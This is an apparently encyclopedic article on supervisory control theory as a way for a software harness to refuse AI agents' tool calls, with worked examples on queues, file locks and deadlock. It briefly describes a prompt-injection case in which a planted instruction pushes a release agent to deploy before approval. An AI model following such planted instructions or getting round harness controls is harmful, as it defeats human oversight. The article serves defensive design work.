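# Supervisory Control Theory as a Framework for Overseeing Multi-Agent AI

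## Background: events, plants, supervisors and AI agents

Supervisory control theory is a branch of control engineering for systems that operate in separate steps, such as a lift, a printer or a communication protocol. It provides ways to compute a controller, called the supervisor, that keeps such a system within a set of permitted sequences of steps. The supervisor acts only by blocking some of the steps that the system could take next at each moment. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded the theory in the 1980s, and its intended uses included factories, traffic and databases. Some researchers now apply it to AI agents built on language models. These agents also act in separate steps, calling one software tool after another, and a call that is harmless at one point in a job can do damage if it is made too early or too many times.

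### Events, strings and automata

A discrete-event system stays in one state until an event moves it abruptly to another. An event might be a customer joining a queue, a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet. Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, ignores when events occur and keeps only their order, so a run of the system is a list of event names. That is enough to express a rule such as "test before you deploy", but a rule such as "answer within ten minutes" needs one of the timed versions of the theory.

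Let Σ be the finite set of event names. A *string* is a finite sequence of events from Σ, including the empty string ε, which contains no events. A string u is a *prefix* of v if v begins with u, so that v = uw for some string w. A *language* is any set of strings, such as the set of all sequences a given system can produce. The system's language contains every prefix of each of its strings, because a system that has done *a*, *b* and *c* in that order must earlier have done only *a* and *b*.

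Most languages of interest contain infinitely many strings, so engineers describe them with an *automaton*, a map of states and the events that lead from one state to another. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of events, a rule giving the next state for each event possible in a state, an initial state, and a subset of *marked* states. A finite automaton has finitely many states. Cai (2024), in *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, uses the example of an office printer with three states: idle, working and broken. The event *start* takes the printer from idle to working. Finishing the job or stopping it manually returns the printer to idle. A *breakdown* takes it from working to broken, and *fix* takes it from broken to idle. Any sequence of events the printer can follow from the idle state is a string in its language, such as *start, breakdown, fix, start*.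 The string *start, start* is not in the language, because *start* cannot occur in the working state.

Marked states are states the designer wants the system to be able to reach. Cai marks the printer's idle and working states, in which it is functioning properly. For Ramadge and Wonham, a marked state can represent a completed task, which is a more useful interpretation for agents that have tasks to complete. Reaching a marked state does not end the run, and the machine may immediately start its next job.

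### The plant and its supervisor

Control engineers call the system under control the *plant*, whatever it is made of. Its language, L, contains every sequence of events it could produce without supervision. The *specification*, or legal language, is a second language, K, which contains the sequences the designers permit. Designers usually write it as a separate, small automaton.

Whether a supervisor can restrict L to K depends on which events are *controllable*, meaning that the supervisor can prevent them, and which are *uncontrollable*. For the printer, Cai treats *start*, *manual stop* and *fix* as controllable, and automatic finishing and *breakdown* as uncontrollable. A supervisor can therefore easily enforce a specification under which nobody ever stops the printer by hand, but no supervisor can enforce one under which the printer never breaks down once it is working. The general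 test is whether the specification is itself controllable, meaning that no uncontrollable event can take the plant outside it.

Formally, a supervisor is a function f that assigns to each string of past events the set of events allowed next. Plant and supervisor form a feedback loop. Suppose the plant has so far produced the string w. The supervisor looks up f(w), which must include every uncontrollable event. The plant then generates some event σ that is physically possible after w and also belongs to f(w). The history is now wσ, the supervisor looks up f(wσ), and the cycle repeats. The language of the supervised plant, L_f, follows from two rules:

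- ε belongs to L_f;
- wσ belongs to L_f exactly when w belongs to L_f, wσ belongs to L, and σ belongs to f(w).

The supervisor enforces the specification if every string in L_f lies in K. In practice, it is often a finite automaton that changes state with each event it observes and has a list of allowed events for each state, so it does not have to store the whole history.

The supervisor cannot make an event happen, so something else has to drive the plant. *Supervisor Synthesis*, by Fokkink, Goorden and colleagues, describes a movable bridge on which a human operator stops the traffic and raises the deck, while the supervisor blocks the command to open unless the barriers are closed. A supervisor that refused every command would keep the bridge safe but make it useless. The theory therefore also requires the supervisor to be *maximally permissive*, meaning that it refuses nothing that another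 supervisor meeting the same requirements could allow, and *nonblocking*, meaning that it always leaves some way to complete the task.

### Origins and industrial use

Around 1980, control theory dealt mostly with systems that obey differential equations. Other specialists simulated discrete-event systems or designed controllers for them by trial and error. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that work on these systems largely lacked formal methods for synthesising a controller, and often didn't clearly separate the controller from what it controlled. Ramadge and Wonham addressed these problems in a 1982 paper and a full journal version in 1987. They called their controller a "supervisor" because controllers conventionally force things to happen, while theirs only disabled events. Computer scientists thought the use of automata trivial, and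 one anonymous reviewer on the engineering side wrote that automata "have no place in control engineering". The third journal to consider the paper accepted it.

As late as 2018, Wonham and colleagues counted few realistic applications in industry, which they attributed mainly to a lack of industrial-strength software. One application they listed was the patient-support system of an MRI scanner, whose model has more than six billion states. Dutch waterways have since become the best-documented case. Fokkink and colleagues report that controller code generated from a synthesised supervisor has run a rotating bridge in the Wilhelmina canal in ordinary operation. In March 2025 the infrastructure agency Rijkswaterstaat was ready to make the method standard for renovations of movable bridges and locks, according to IO+'s *Synthesis-Based Engineering for bridge and lock renovations* (2025). But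 the agency uses the method to make the requirements in its tenders more precise, and outside contractors still develop the control software, according to *Successful collaboration with RWS* by TNO-ESI, one of the agency's research partners.

### Language-model agents as a source of events

A language model by itself only writes text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop and acts on what it writes. The model writes a *tool call*, a request to do something outside the conversation, such as run a test suite or delete a file. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model sees next, and the model then writes another request. Practitioners call this software a harness or scaffold. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, reserve the term *execution harness* for the part that admits or refuses each proposed call. They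 treat the harness as trusted and the model's proposals as untrusted, because the model reads web pages and documents where an attacker may have planted instructions.

Their main example is a release agent, which plans a software patch, runs tests and a security scan, obtains a person's approval and deploys the result. Suppose a hidden instruction in the bug description tells the agent to deploy immediately. The call to deploy looks the same before the approval as after it, so only the string of earlier events distinguishes the two cases. The same is true when an agent uses one approval twice, or when two agents both hold a lock meant for one. A specification over strings can express failures of this kind.

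Reading an agent's run as a string takes only some abstraction, because tool calls are already separate, named acts. A harness that handles calls one at a time also puts those of several concurrent agents into a single order. But the arguments of a call can be almost any text, and Σ has to be finite, so the designer must sort calls and results into a limited number of kinds. In Gu and Zhu's model, for example, an email can be represented by its class instead of its full content. This sorting loses information. If "send message" is a single event, a supervisor cannot tell a harmless message from one containing a stolen password. The string also leaves out any reasoning an agent does between calls.

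The position of the harness determines which events are controllable. The agent's own tool calls, messages and memory writes pass through the harness before they take effect, so it can refuse them. It cannot refuse tool results, human decisions, incoming messages or outside incidents. For example, the harness of a release agent can refuse *deploy* but not *tests failed*. In the classical theory, a refused event does not occur and nothing more follows. A language-model agent receives the refusal as an error message and may try again, which requires another run of the model.

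### Neighbouring ideas

Engineers also use the phrase "supervisory control" in two other senses. In human-factors research, especially Thomas Sheridan's work at MIT, the supervisor is a person in charge of automation. A text published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides that person's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. In industry, the phrase usually refers to supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). NIST, the US standards institute, defines SCADA as a computerised system that gathers and processes data and applies operational controls over long distances, typically for power transmission or pipelines. In Ramadge and Wonham's sense, a supervisor is a function that software computes from a model of the plant. One installation can combine all of these. On a Dutch bridge, the human operator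 works through a graphical interface, and the synthesised supervisor sits between that interface and the motors.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) complain that writers on AI conflate oversight with control, and they propose a distinction. Control is operational and acts beforehand or in real time to prevent a failure. Oversight involves monitoring, review and remedy, or work on policy and governance. For example, a gate that withholds *deploy* until an approval arrives is control, while an auditor who reads the log a week later and finds that the approver never opened the file is exercising oversight. The two depend on each other, since oversight can prevent a failure only by triggering some control. Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" to cover both, which may confuse readers of Ramadge and Wonham, whose supervisor only exercises control.

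They also note that control without a human in the loop requires someone to have formalised the relevant systems and the situations in which the limits apply. Engineers routinely do this for a fuel injector, but it is much harder for a general-purpose agent with a web browser. A supervisor computed from a poor model of the agent's surroundings inherits that model's faults.

### A writer and a reviewer

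The definitions are easiest to see in a small system of two agents. It adapts a factory problem that Villa and Zavatteri, in *Class Notes on Supervisory Control*, take from Ramadge and Wonham's 1987 paper, in which one machine passes workpieces to another through a buffer with room for a single piece. Here the machines become language-model agents, the workpieces become drafts, and the breakdowns in the original drop out. A writer agent produces drafts and puts them in a queue with one slot. A reviewer agent takes them out and reviews them. There are four events:

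| Event | What happens | Can the harness refuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | The writer starts a draft | Yes |
| f1 | The writer finishes the draft, which goes into the queue | No |
| s2 | The reviewer starts a review, which empties the slot | Yes |
| f2 | The reviewer finishes the review | No |

An agent starts work by making a tool call, which passes through the harness. The harness detects that the work has finished only after it happens.

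Each agent is an automaton with two states, idle and busy. The writer moves from idle to busy on s1 and back on f1, and the reviewer does the same on s2 and f2. The plant is the two agents running in parallel. They share no events and neither waits for the other, so the plant has four states, and its language contains every interleaving of their event sequences.

The queue is modelled in the specification, which forbids overfilling it or starting a review when the queue is empty. An automaton with two states, *empty* and *full*, expresses both rules. The event f1 is legal only when the queue is empty and makes it full, while s2 is legal only when the queue is full and makes it empty. The events s1 and f2 are always legal and leave the queue unchanged. So f1 and s2 must alternate, beginning with f1. The designers impose this rule because the plant itself allows the writer to deliver a second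 draft while the first is still in the queue. The task is complete in the marked state, where both agents are idle and the queue is empty.

After s1 f1 s2 f2, one draft has gone through the whole process and the task is complete. After s1 f1, the run is legal but unfinished, with a draft waiting in the queue. In s1 f1 s2 s1 f1, which is also legal, the writer delivers a second draft while the reviewer is still reading the first. A run that begins with s2 is illegal because there is nothing to review. The string s1 f1 s1 f1 is also illegal because it puts two drafts in one slot. Its first three events are legal, but the harness cannot refuse the fourth, f1.

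## Computing a supervisor when some events cannot be refused

In the illegal run s1 f1 s1 f1, the harness could still have refused the third event, when the writer asked to start a second draft while the first was waiting in the queue. But starting that draft broke no rule. To enforce the queue rule, a supervisor therefore has to refuse some legal events because of what might follow them. Supervisory control theory has a test for this problem in a specification, and an algorithm that finds which legal events to refuse.

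### The controllability condition

The test uses the *prefix closure* of the specification K, written K̄. This is the set of all prefixes of strings in K, so it contains every permitted run along with every unfinished run that could still become one. Let Σ_u be the set of uncontrollable events. Then K is *controllable* with respect to the plant's language L if it meets this condition:

- for every string w in K̄ and every event u in Σ_u, if wu belongs to L, then wu belongs to K̄.

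Ramadge and Wonham write the condition as K̄Σ_u ∩ L ⊆ K̄, where K̄Σ_u is the set of strings formed by adding one uncontrollable event to the end of a string in K̄. Lima (2002) puts it more simply in the lecture slides *Discrete Event Dynamic Systems*: "If you cannot prevent it, then it should be legal".

The queue rule fails this test when w is s1 f1 s1 and u is f1, because the plant can produce s1 f1 s1 f1 but that string is not in K̄.

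Whether a rule is controllable depends on the plant as well as the rule. If the writer's own software never started a draft while the queue was full, L would not contain s1 f1 s1 f1, and the same queue rule would pass. The condition also places no restriction on events the supervisor can refuse, so if every event were controllable, every specification would pass.

### When a supervisor exists

Ramadge and Wonham proved that this condition determines which specifications a supervisor can enforce exactly. Suppose the supervisor observes every event, and let K be a nonempty subset of L. Then some supervisor f makes the supervised language L_f equal to K if and only if K is controllable and *prefix-closed*, meaning that K contains every prefix of its strings.

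To see why K must have these properties, suppose that some f achieves L_f = K. The supervised system generates every prefix of a string before the string itself, so K is prefix-closed. Take a string w in K and an uncontrollable event u that the plant can produce after w. Since f(w) must include every uncontrollable event, wu is in L_f and therefore in K, as controllability requires.

For the other direction, suppose K is prefix-closed and controllable. After each string w in K, let f(w) contain every uncontrollable event and each controllable event σ for which wσ is in K. Then L_f = K, by induction on string length. Both contain the empty string. Suppose both contain w and the plant can produce σ next. If σ is controllable, f(w) includes it exactly when wσ is in K. If σ is uncontrollable, f(w) always includes it, and wσ is in K because K is controllable. In both cases, wσ is in L_f exactly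 when it is in K.

This half of the proof also shows how to construct the supervisor. As Lima points out, any automaton whose language is K can serve as the supervisor, because the events available in each of its states are the ones to allow. The construction requires full observation, since f(w) may differ for any two strings and the supervisor has to know which one has occurred.

### The largest controllable sublanguage

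If a specification fails the test, the supervisor must enforce a stricter one, but to be maximally permissive, it must be no stricter than necessary. Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* therefore reduces the problem of finding a supervisor to finding the largest controllable language within the legal language.

K always has a largest controllable sublanguage, because the union of controllable languages is controllable. Two controllable languages inside K might each permit runs that the other forbids, but their union permits the runs of both. To see that the union is controllable, suppose K₁ and K₂ are controllable, and let w be a prefix of some string in their union. Then w is a prefix of a string in one of them, say K₁. If an uncontrollable event u can follow w, the controllability of K₁ guarantees that wu is also a prefix of a string in K₁,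 and hence of a string in the union. The same argument works for infinitely many languages, so the union of all controllable languages inside K is the largest one.

The union of all controllable languages inside K is itself controllable, so it is the largest controllable language inside K. It is called the *supremal controllable sublanguage* of K, written K↑. When K is prefix-closed, K↑ is too, so some supervisor can enforce it.

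The supervisor for K↑ is maximally permissive. If a supervisor keeps the plant inside K, the existence theorem implies that the language L_f it produces is controllable. L_f therefore lies inside K↑, so the supervisor for K↑ permits every run that any safe supervisor would permit. Permissiveness here concerns only which runs remain possible, not how quickly the agents finish or how many refusals they run into.

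Control problems do not always have a unique best solution. Ramadge and Wonham note that this property is lost in some extensions of the theory that allow for communication delays or simultaneous events. When a unique best solution exists, a designer can look for it instead of choosing among many candidates that cannot be ranked against each other.

K↑ can also be empty, which happens when uncontrollable events alone can break the rule from the start. No supervisor can enforce the rule then, so the designers must change the plant or loosen the rule. For loosening the rule, Lima's slides include a counterpart to K↑, the smallest prefix-closed controllable language that contains K. It adds to K only what the supervisor could not have prevented. For the queue, it would allow the second delivery into a full slot but nothing after it, so a designer would probably prefer to write a better rule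 by hand.

### Deleting states until nothing changes

Wonham and Ramadge (1987), in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, gave a procedure for computing K↑. It produces a sequence of shrinking languages, beginning with K₀ = K. Each new language K_{j+1} keeps only those strings of K that are safe at every point for one more step, meaning that no uncontrollable event can carry any of their prefixes out of the prefix closure of K_j. When a step removes nothing, the procedure has reached K↑. If finite automata describe both the plant and the specification, this takes finitely many steps, and each step amounts to deleting states from a combined automaton:

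1. Build the product of the plant and the specification. Each state of the product pairs a plant state with a specification state, and each event updates both. If the plant can produce an event that the specification forbids, record a violation there.
2. Delete the states that the designers have ruled out entirely, such as any in which two agents hold the same lock.
3. Delete every state in which an uncontrollable event causes a violation or leads to a deleted state.
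4. Repeat step 3 until a full pass deletes nothing. If the agents must also be able to complete their task, each round removes the states from which they no longer can.
5. If the initial state has survived, allow a controllable event exactly when it leads to a surviving state. If the initial state is gone, no supervisor can enforce the specification.

Every deletion in step 3 is necessary, because some sequence of uncontrollable events could take the system from a deleted state to a violation. No uncontrollable event leads from a surviving state to a deleted one, so the supervisor in step 5 can keep the system in the surviving states by refusing only controllable events.

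The plant for the writer and reviewer has four states and the queue specification has two, so their product has eight, all of them reachable.

| Writer | Reviewer | Queue | Uncontrollable events possible | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | idle | empty | none | kept |
| busy | idle | empty | f1 | kept |
| idle | busy | empty | f2 | kept |
| busy | busy | empty | f1, f2 | kept |
| idle | idle | full | none | kept |
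| idle | busy | full | f2 | kept |
| busy | idle | full | f1, a violation | deleted |
| busy | busy | full | f1, a violation; f2 | deleted |

The first pass deletes the two states in which the writer is working while the queue is full, because the draft will arrive and the harness cannot refuse f1. The second pass looks for uncontrollable events that lead from a surviving state to a deleted one. It finds none, because only s1 does this and the harness can refuse s1. The algorithm stops with six states left.

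The resulting supervisor refuses s1 whenever the queue is full, one step before harm could occur. It also refuses s2 whenever the queue is empty, as the specification already required. The writer may still begin a second draft as soon as the reviewer takes the first, so the two agents can work at the same time.

To guarantee this safety, the supervisor also excludes some runs that break no rule. In the run s1 f1 s1 s2 f1, the writer starts a second draft while the first is waiting, but the reviewer collects the first before the writer finishes the second. The supervisor excludes this run because it can't make the reviewer act in time.

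One pass of deletion was enough for the queue, but one deletion can force another. Lima gives an example with two database transactions. Transaction 1 performs a₁ and then b₁, and transaction 2 performs a₂ and then b₂. A schedule is legal only if the transaction that performs its *a* operation first also performs its *b* operation first. Suppose the supervisor can refuse only transaction 1's operations. After a₁ a₂, transaction 2 may perform b₂ before transaction 1 performs b₁, so the string a₁ a₂ must be deleted. But the supervisor can't refuse a₂ either, so a₁ must be deleted too. The supervisor must therefore act two steps before the violation, by refusing a₁ until transaction 2 has begun.

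### What the computation costs

Each pass checks at most every event in every state, and every pass except the last deletes at least one state. For a product with |Q| states and |Σ| events, the total work therefore grows no faster than |Q|²|Σ|. Ramadge and Wonham state a similar bound, proportional to m²n², for a plant with m states and a specification with n. Testing whether K is controllable takes less work, since it requires a single pass over at most mn states.

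Engineers compute the supervisor before the agents run. In Gu and Zhu's design, the supervisor's part of each decision is then to look up the calls allowed in the current state in a table. The difficulty is the size of the product, because each added agent multiplies the number of states.

A computed supervisor is often larger than it needs to be. In an example from Ramadge and Wonham, a cat and a mouse move through a maze of five rooms with one-way doors, and the supervisor can close every door but one. It must keep the animals out of the same room while leaving them a way back to where they started. The combined model has 25 states, one for each combination of positions, but the final supervisor has only two. Once the cat leaves its home room, the supervisor shuts the mouse in. Once the mouse leaves, it shuts the cat in and keeps the mouse to rooms from which it can return. The queue supervisor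 shrinks too, because it only has to track whether the queue is full. A person can check a short rule more easily than a long table of states. But finding the smallest supervisor is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case, and engineers generally settle for a reasonably small one.

### Which agent events a harness can refuse

The algorithm takes the division between controllable and uncontrollable events as given, so its guarantee depends on that division being accurate. In Gu and Zhu's division, a harness can refuse only what the agents do. It still has some influence over most other events, because it can often refuse an earlier event that makes them possible or harmful.

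| Event | Can the harness refuse it? | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's tool call, message or memory write | Yes | The event itself |
| The result of a tool call | No | The call that would produce it |
| Completion of a job already under way | No | The start of the job |
| A person's approval or rejection | No | The request for a decision, or the action it would authorise |
| A message from outside | No | The calls an agent makes in response |
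| An outside incident | No | Calls that would leave the system exposed to it |

A harness can hide a tool result from the model, but if the result reports a completed payment, hiding it does not reverse the payment. A message between two agents is controllable if both run behind the same harness, because the harness can prevent the message from arriving by refusing to send it. If another company runs the sending agent, the message is uncontrollable.

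The division between controllable and uncontrollable events also depends partly on design. The writer's f1 is uncontrollable because finishing a draft and placing it in the queue are a single event. If the engineers made delivery a separate tool call, the harness could refuse it until the slot was free, and the writer could start its second draft early without risk to the queue.

Classing an uncontrollable event as controllable makes the guarantee false. Suppose the designers of the queue wrongly assume that the harness can refuse f1. The queue rule then passes the controllability test, the algorithm deletes nothing, and the supervisor lets the writer start a draft while the queue is full, because it is designed to refuse f1 if the slot is still occupied. The refusal has no effect, and the second draft overwrites the first or gets lost. The supervisor's automaton also has no transition for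 this event, so its record of the queue may be wrong from then on. Gu and Zhu show a similar error in software deployment. When they treat the completion of a rollout as refusable, the computation finds a safe way to deploy in a design that has none.

The opposite mistake, classing a refusable event as uncontrollable, is less dangerous because the supervisor only fails to use a power it has. Gu and Zhu observe that enlarging the set of uncontrollable events rules out some safe supervisors but never adds new ones. The resulting supervisor may be needlessly strict, and if too many events are classed this way K↑ may be empty, but any supervisor the algorithm finds will be safe. Designers who are unsure whether an event can be refused should therefore treat it as uncontrollable.

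Some rules for agents don't need this kind of foresight. To ensure that deployments never outnumber approvals, a harness only has to count the unused approvals and refuse *deploy* when there are none. In Gu and Zhu's analysis, this is enough because only a controllable event uses up an approval. A rule against publishing during a release freeze does need foresight, because an incident can start a freeze at any moment, including after a rollout has begun. Gu and Zhu use the full deletion procedure for conditions that an uncontrollable event can overturn.

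### Forcing an event to happen

The supervisor described so far can act only by refusing events. If the reviewer never asks to start a review, the queue stays full, and the supervisor keeps refusing the writer but cannot start the review itself. Real controllers also issue commands, such as changing a traffic light to green. Wonham and colleagues note that engineers can represent such forcing within the classical theory, but the usual method is to rewrite the plant model so that forcing is expressed as refusal, which can add states.

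Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, build forcing into the theory directly. They designate some events as *forcible*, meaning the supervisor can make them happen immediately, before anything else the plant might do, including uncontrollable events. Being forcible is separate from being controllable. For example, air traffic controllers can order a plane to land within fifteen minutes, but can't prevent it from landing eventually.

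They weaken the controllability condition to match. After each permitted string, at least one of two things must now hold:

- every uncontrollable event that the plant can produce next keeps the run on a permitted path, as before;
- some forcible event keeps the run on a permitted path, and the specification permits no unforcible event at that point.

In the second option, the supervisor forces an event before any other can occur. Reniers and Cai prove that a supervisor able to force and refuse events can enforce a specification without blocking exactly when the specification has this property. Unions of languages with the property also have it, so every specification again contains a largest enforceable language.

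The algorithm changes only in how it treats a state from which an uncontrollable event leads to an unsafe state. It can now keep that state if a forcible event leads from it to a safe one. The algorithm has to list the states it keeps this way, because later deletions may remove the safe destination, and it must then delete the kept state too. The worst-case complexity is still proportional to |Q|²|Σ|.

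One of their case studies is a line of two machines with the same structure as the writer and reviewer. Ordinary synthesis removes the same two states as before. Suppose the harness can force s2, the start of a review. When the writer is busy, the reviewer idle and the queue full, the harness can empty the queue by starting a review before the second draft arrives. Synthesis can then keep that state, which makes the run s1 f1 s1 s2 f1 possible. It must still remove the state in which both agents are busy and the queue is full, because the reviewer can't start a new review in the middle of another. It could keep that state only if the harness could also force f2, the end of a review.

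A machine might allow that, but a language model can't be made to complete a sound review at a chosen moment. Forcing s2 guarantees only that a review begins. The discrete-event model also has no clock, so "before the second draft arrives" is an assumption about speed. A harness could satisfy it by starting the reviewer in the same step that lets the writer begin, so that f1 can't occur in between.

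Reniers and Cai also qualify "maximally permissive" for their supervisors. When several forcible events would each keep the run safe, their supervisor lists them all, but any implementation must pick one. If the supervisor itself has to make that choice, there is generally no single most permissive supervisor.

Forcing becomes harder when the supervisor can't see every event. In Tong and Cai (2026), *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, the supervisor can force events but not refuse them, and it must make the same decision after any two histories that produce the same observations. A forced event pre-empts all others, so forcing an event that is needed after one history can prevent a legal event after the other. Tong and Cai define a property called *forcing consistency*, which requires a single set of forced events that produces the right result in every history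 that fits the observations. They prove that a supervisor can enforce a specification exactly when the specification has this property.

Unlike controllability, forcing consistency is not preserved under unions. In one of their examples, an unseen event first takes the system down one of two branches. On one branch, everything is legal. On the other, an illegal event is possible, and the supervisor can prevent it by forcing an event f. The supervisor can restrict the system to the harmless branch and then leave it alone, or it can permit both branches and always force f, which rules out a legal event on the harmless branch. Each policy permits a run that the other excludes, and no policy permits all the legal runs, so the designers have to decide which legal runs to give up.

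## Keeping agents able to finish: blocking and deadlock

A harness that refuses every tool call is safe but useless. A more permissive supervisor can still fail if it lets agents reach a state from which they cannot finish their task. Controllability does not prevent this, because it concerns only illegal events. *A Process Algebra for Supervisory Coordination* (2011) describes an automated production system that gets stuck under supervision even though it trivially satisfies its control requirements, which forbid nothing.

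### What nonblocking requires

Let L_f be the language of the supervised plant, as before, and let M_f contain those strings in L_f that end in a marked state, where the task is complete. The supervisor is *nonblocking* if every run it permits can still become a completed one:

- for every string w in L_f, there is a string t, possibly empty, such that wt belongs to M_f.

Equivalently, the prefix closure of M_f is L_f. A state is *blocking* if the system can reach it but cannot reach any marked state from it. A blocking state in which no event is possible is a *deadlock*. In one version of Cai's printer model, for example, the owner may throw away a broken printer, and nothing can happen to it after that. In a *livelock*, events continue but cannot lead to a marked state. For example, a writer agent and a reviewer agent could exchange drafts indefinitely if the reviewer rejects every draft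 that lacks a source and the writer has no tool for finding one.

Deadlock and livelock can look alike from outside when the agents are language models. Two deadlocked agents may keep retrying refused calls, running up charges for model calls while the plant stays in the same state.

The harness that refuses everything still meets the definition of nonblocking. In the writer and reviewer example, the initial state is marked because no work is outstanding. A supervisor that always refuses s1 keeps the system in that state and is therefore nonblocking. Maximal permissiveness rules out such a supervisor. Designers can also require more than one kind of completion. *Supervisory Control with Progressive Events* (Ware and Malik, 2014) describes an extension in which a supervisor must be nonblocking for several sets of marked states at once. If each agent's finished job had its own set, a supervisor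 could not satisfy the requirement by shutting one agent out.

### Removing unsafe states and dead ends in turn

Deleting an unsafe state can cut off another state's only route to completion, leaving that state a dead end. Deleting the dead end then makes a third state unsafe if an uncontrollable event leads from the third state to the dead end. Synthesis therefore alternates between deleting unsafe states, as described earlier, and searching backwards from the marked states to delete every state the search does not reach.

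The algorithm stops when neither operation deletes anything. Cai illustrates it with a warehouse robot that must deliver an item without entering an area where people work. Traffic lights can stop some of the robot's moves but not others. At one place on the upper route, no light can stop the robot from driving into the human area, so the first operation deletes that place. The place before it is now a dead end, so the second operation deletes it. No light can stop the robot from entering this dead end from the start of the upper route, so the first operation deletes the start as well. The finished supervisor therefore keeps the robot off the upper route.

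A largest solution still exists when supervisors must also be nonblocking. If two supervisors are both safe and nonblocking, any run that one permits has a completion that the same supervisor permits, so the union of their languages is nonblocking too.

### Two agents and two files

Suppose two coding agents both need to edit files A and B. Agent 1 takes A and then B (events a1 and b1), edits them, and releases both (r1). Agent 2 takes B and then A (b2 and a2) before releasing both (r2). The harness can stop an agent from taking a file but not from releasing files. The task is complete when neither agent holds a file.

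Each agent can hold no files, its first file or both, which gives nine combinations. Two agents can't hold the same file at once, which rules out three of them. The agents can reach the other six.

| Agent 1 holds | Agent 2 holds | Legal next events | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | a1, b2 | kept (marked) |
| A | nothing | b1, b2 | kept, but b2 refused |
| A and B | nothing | r1 | kept |
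| nothing | B | a2, a1 | kept, but a1 refused |
| nothing | A and B | r2 | kept |
| A | B | none | deleted (deadlock) |

The first operation deletes nothing, because the harness can refuse every illegal event. The second deletes the last state, in which each agent waits for the file that the other holds. Only two events lead to that state: b2 when agent 1 holds A, and a1 when agent 2 holds B. The harness can refuse both, so the other five states remain. Whichever agent starts first gets to finish. Until it does, the supervisor refuses the other agent's first grab, even though that file is free.

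*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis on robots that transport goods, lists conditions necessary for such a deadlock, one of which is that tasks keep the resources they have while they wait for others. This never happens under the supervisor, because an agent that has to wait has not yet taken anything. Magee and Kramer (2015), in *Concurrency*, give the same example with a printer and a scanner, and suggest having both processes acquire them in the same order. That requires changing the order in at least one process, whereas the supervisor leaves each agent's order unchanged.

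The result is much worse if the harness cannot refuse agent 2, perhaps because another company runs that agent, and only the file server enforces the one-holder rule. Once agent 1 has taken A, agent 2 can take B at any moment and cause the deadlock. The next round must therefore delete the state in which agent 1 holds only A, which means the supervisor has to refuse agent 1's first grab every time. Agent 1 never edits anything, even though the supervised system is nonblocking.

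### Supervisors that block each other

Engineers often compute a separate supervisor for each rule, which saves computation. Suppose two agents share files A and B, and each file has its own supervisor. Each supervisor prevents an agent from taking its file while the other agent has it, but does not restrict access to the other file.

With only the guard for A in place, the agents can share B. After a1 b2, agent 1 takes B as well, finishes and releases both files, and agent 2 then takes A. With only the guard for B, agent 2 finishes first. With both guards in place, the agents deadlock after a1 b2, because the guard for A stops agent 2 from taking A and the guard for B stops agent 1 from taking B, even though each guard is a nonblocking supervisor on its own.

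To rule this out, the two supervisors must be *nonconflicting*. Let M₁ and M₂ be the sets of completed runs that each permits on its own. The supervisors are nonconflicting if M̄₁ ∩ M̄₂ equals the prefix closure of M₁ ∩ M₂, which means that every unfinished run that each supervisor alone would allow to finish has a completion that both permit. The run a1 b2 has no such completion. The guard for A permits it to finish as a1 b2 b1 r1 a2 r2, and the guard for B permits a1 b2 a2 r2 b1 r1, but neither these nor any other completion is permitted by both.

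Cai tests for conflict by building the product of the two automata and checking whether it is nonblocking. For large systems, this can mean building the combined model that separate supervisors were meant to avoid. If the test fails, engineers can compute one supervisor for both rules or add a third that coordinates the first two. In the file example, the third supervisor would prevent the second agent from taking its first file.

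### When completion is possible but never happens

Masopust writes that nonblocking ensures "that every task can be completed", but it does not ensure that the agents will complete it. Ware and Malik note that, for finite systems, these guarantees are equivalent only under a fairness assumption, which requires that any event that is possible infinitely often eventually happens. A language model may not satisfy this assumption, because it can make the same unhelpful choice each time it faces the same situation.

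Timeouts show the difference. Magee and Kramer also consider having a process give up its first device if the second takes too long to become free. This removes the deadlock. But Janicki (2023) points out in *Deadlock* that a process can take the printer, time out and release it over and over. Nobody then copies anything, even though the system is nonblocking throughout. The thesis on mobile robots describes a similar oscillation, in which resolving one deadlock by changing who waits for whom creates another, and resolving that one brings back the first.

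*ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior* (2021) sets a stricter standard. The supervised system must be nonblocking and free of deadlock, and every infinite run must keep returning to marked states. If states are marked when a process has just made a copy, this standard rules out the endless timeouts.

A supervisor may also rely on a route to completion that nobody wants. Ware and Malik describe a supervisor that must keep a computer player from losing a board game while leaving some way for the game to end. If the players can reset the board at any time, the supervisor may let the computer into a hopeless position, because resetting and playing a better game still counts as a way to finish. In their factory example, a user selects which of two products to deliver. Ordinary synthesis produces a supervisor that lets the machine make the wrong product,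 then holds that product back until the user's selection changes.

One solution is to designate some events as *progressive* and require that the system can always finish using only those. A maximally permissive supervisor still exists, and computing it is no harder than without this restriction. In a team of agents, designers would probably want to exclude an operator's restart from the progressive events.

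### Language models as dining philosophers

The best-known deadlock problem, the dining philosophers, comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat. *Generalised Dining Philosophers as Feedback Control* (2018) also requires that no philosopher stays hungry forever. Avoiding deadlock doesn't guarantee this, since one philosopher can starve while others keep eating. The two-file supervisor would permit such starvation, because agent 1 may take the files again each time it releases them.

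*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models in the role of the philosophers. At each step, a model reads who holds its two forks, then chooses to grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it holds, or wait. A philosopher with both forks eats and releases them automatically. An episode lasts at most 30 steps. In the main test, five copies of a model act simultaneously and cannot communicate. In another test, they act one at a time. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in deadlock for five models released in 2025 and for a baseline that picks legal actions at random.

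| Model | Acting simultaneously | Acting one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
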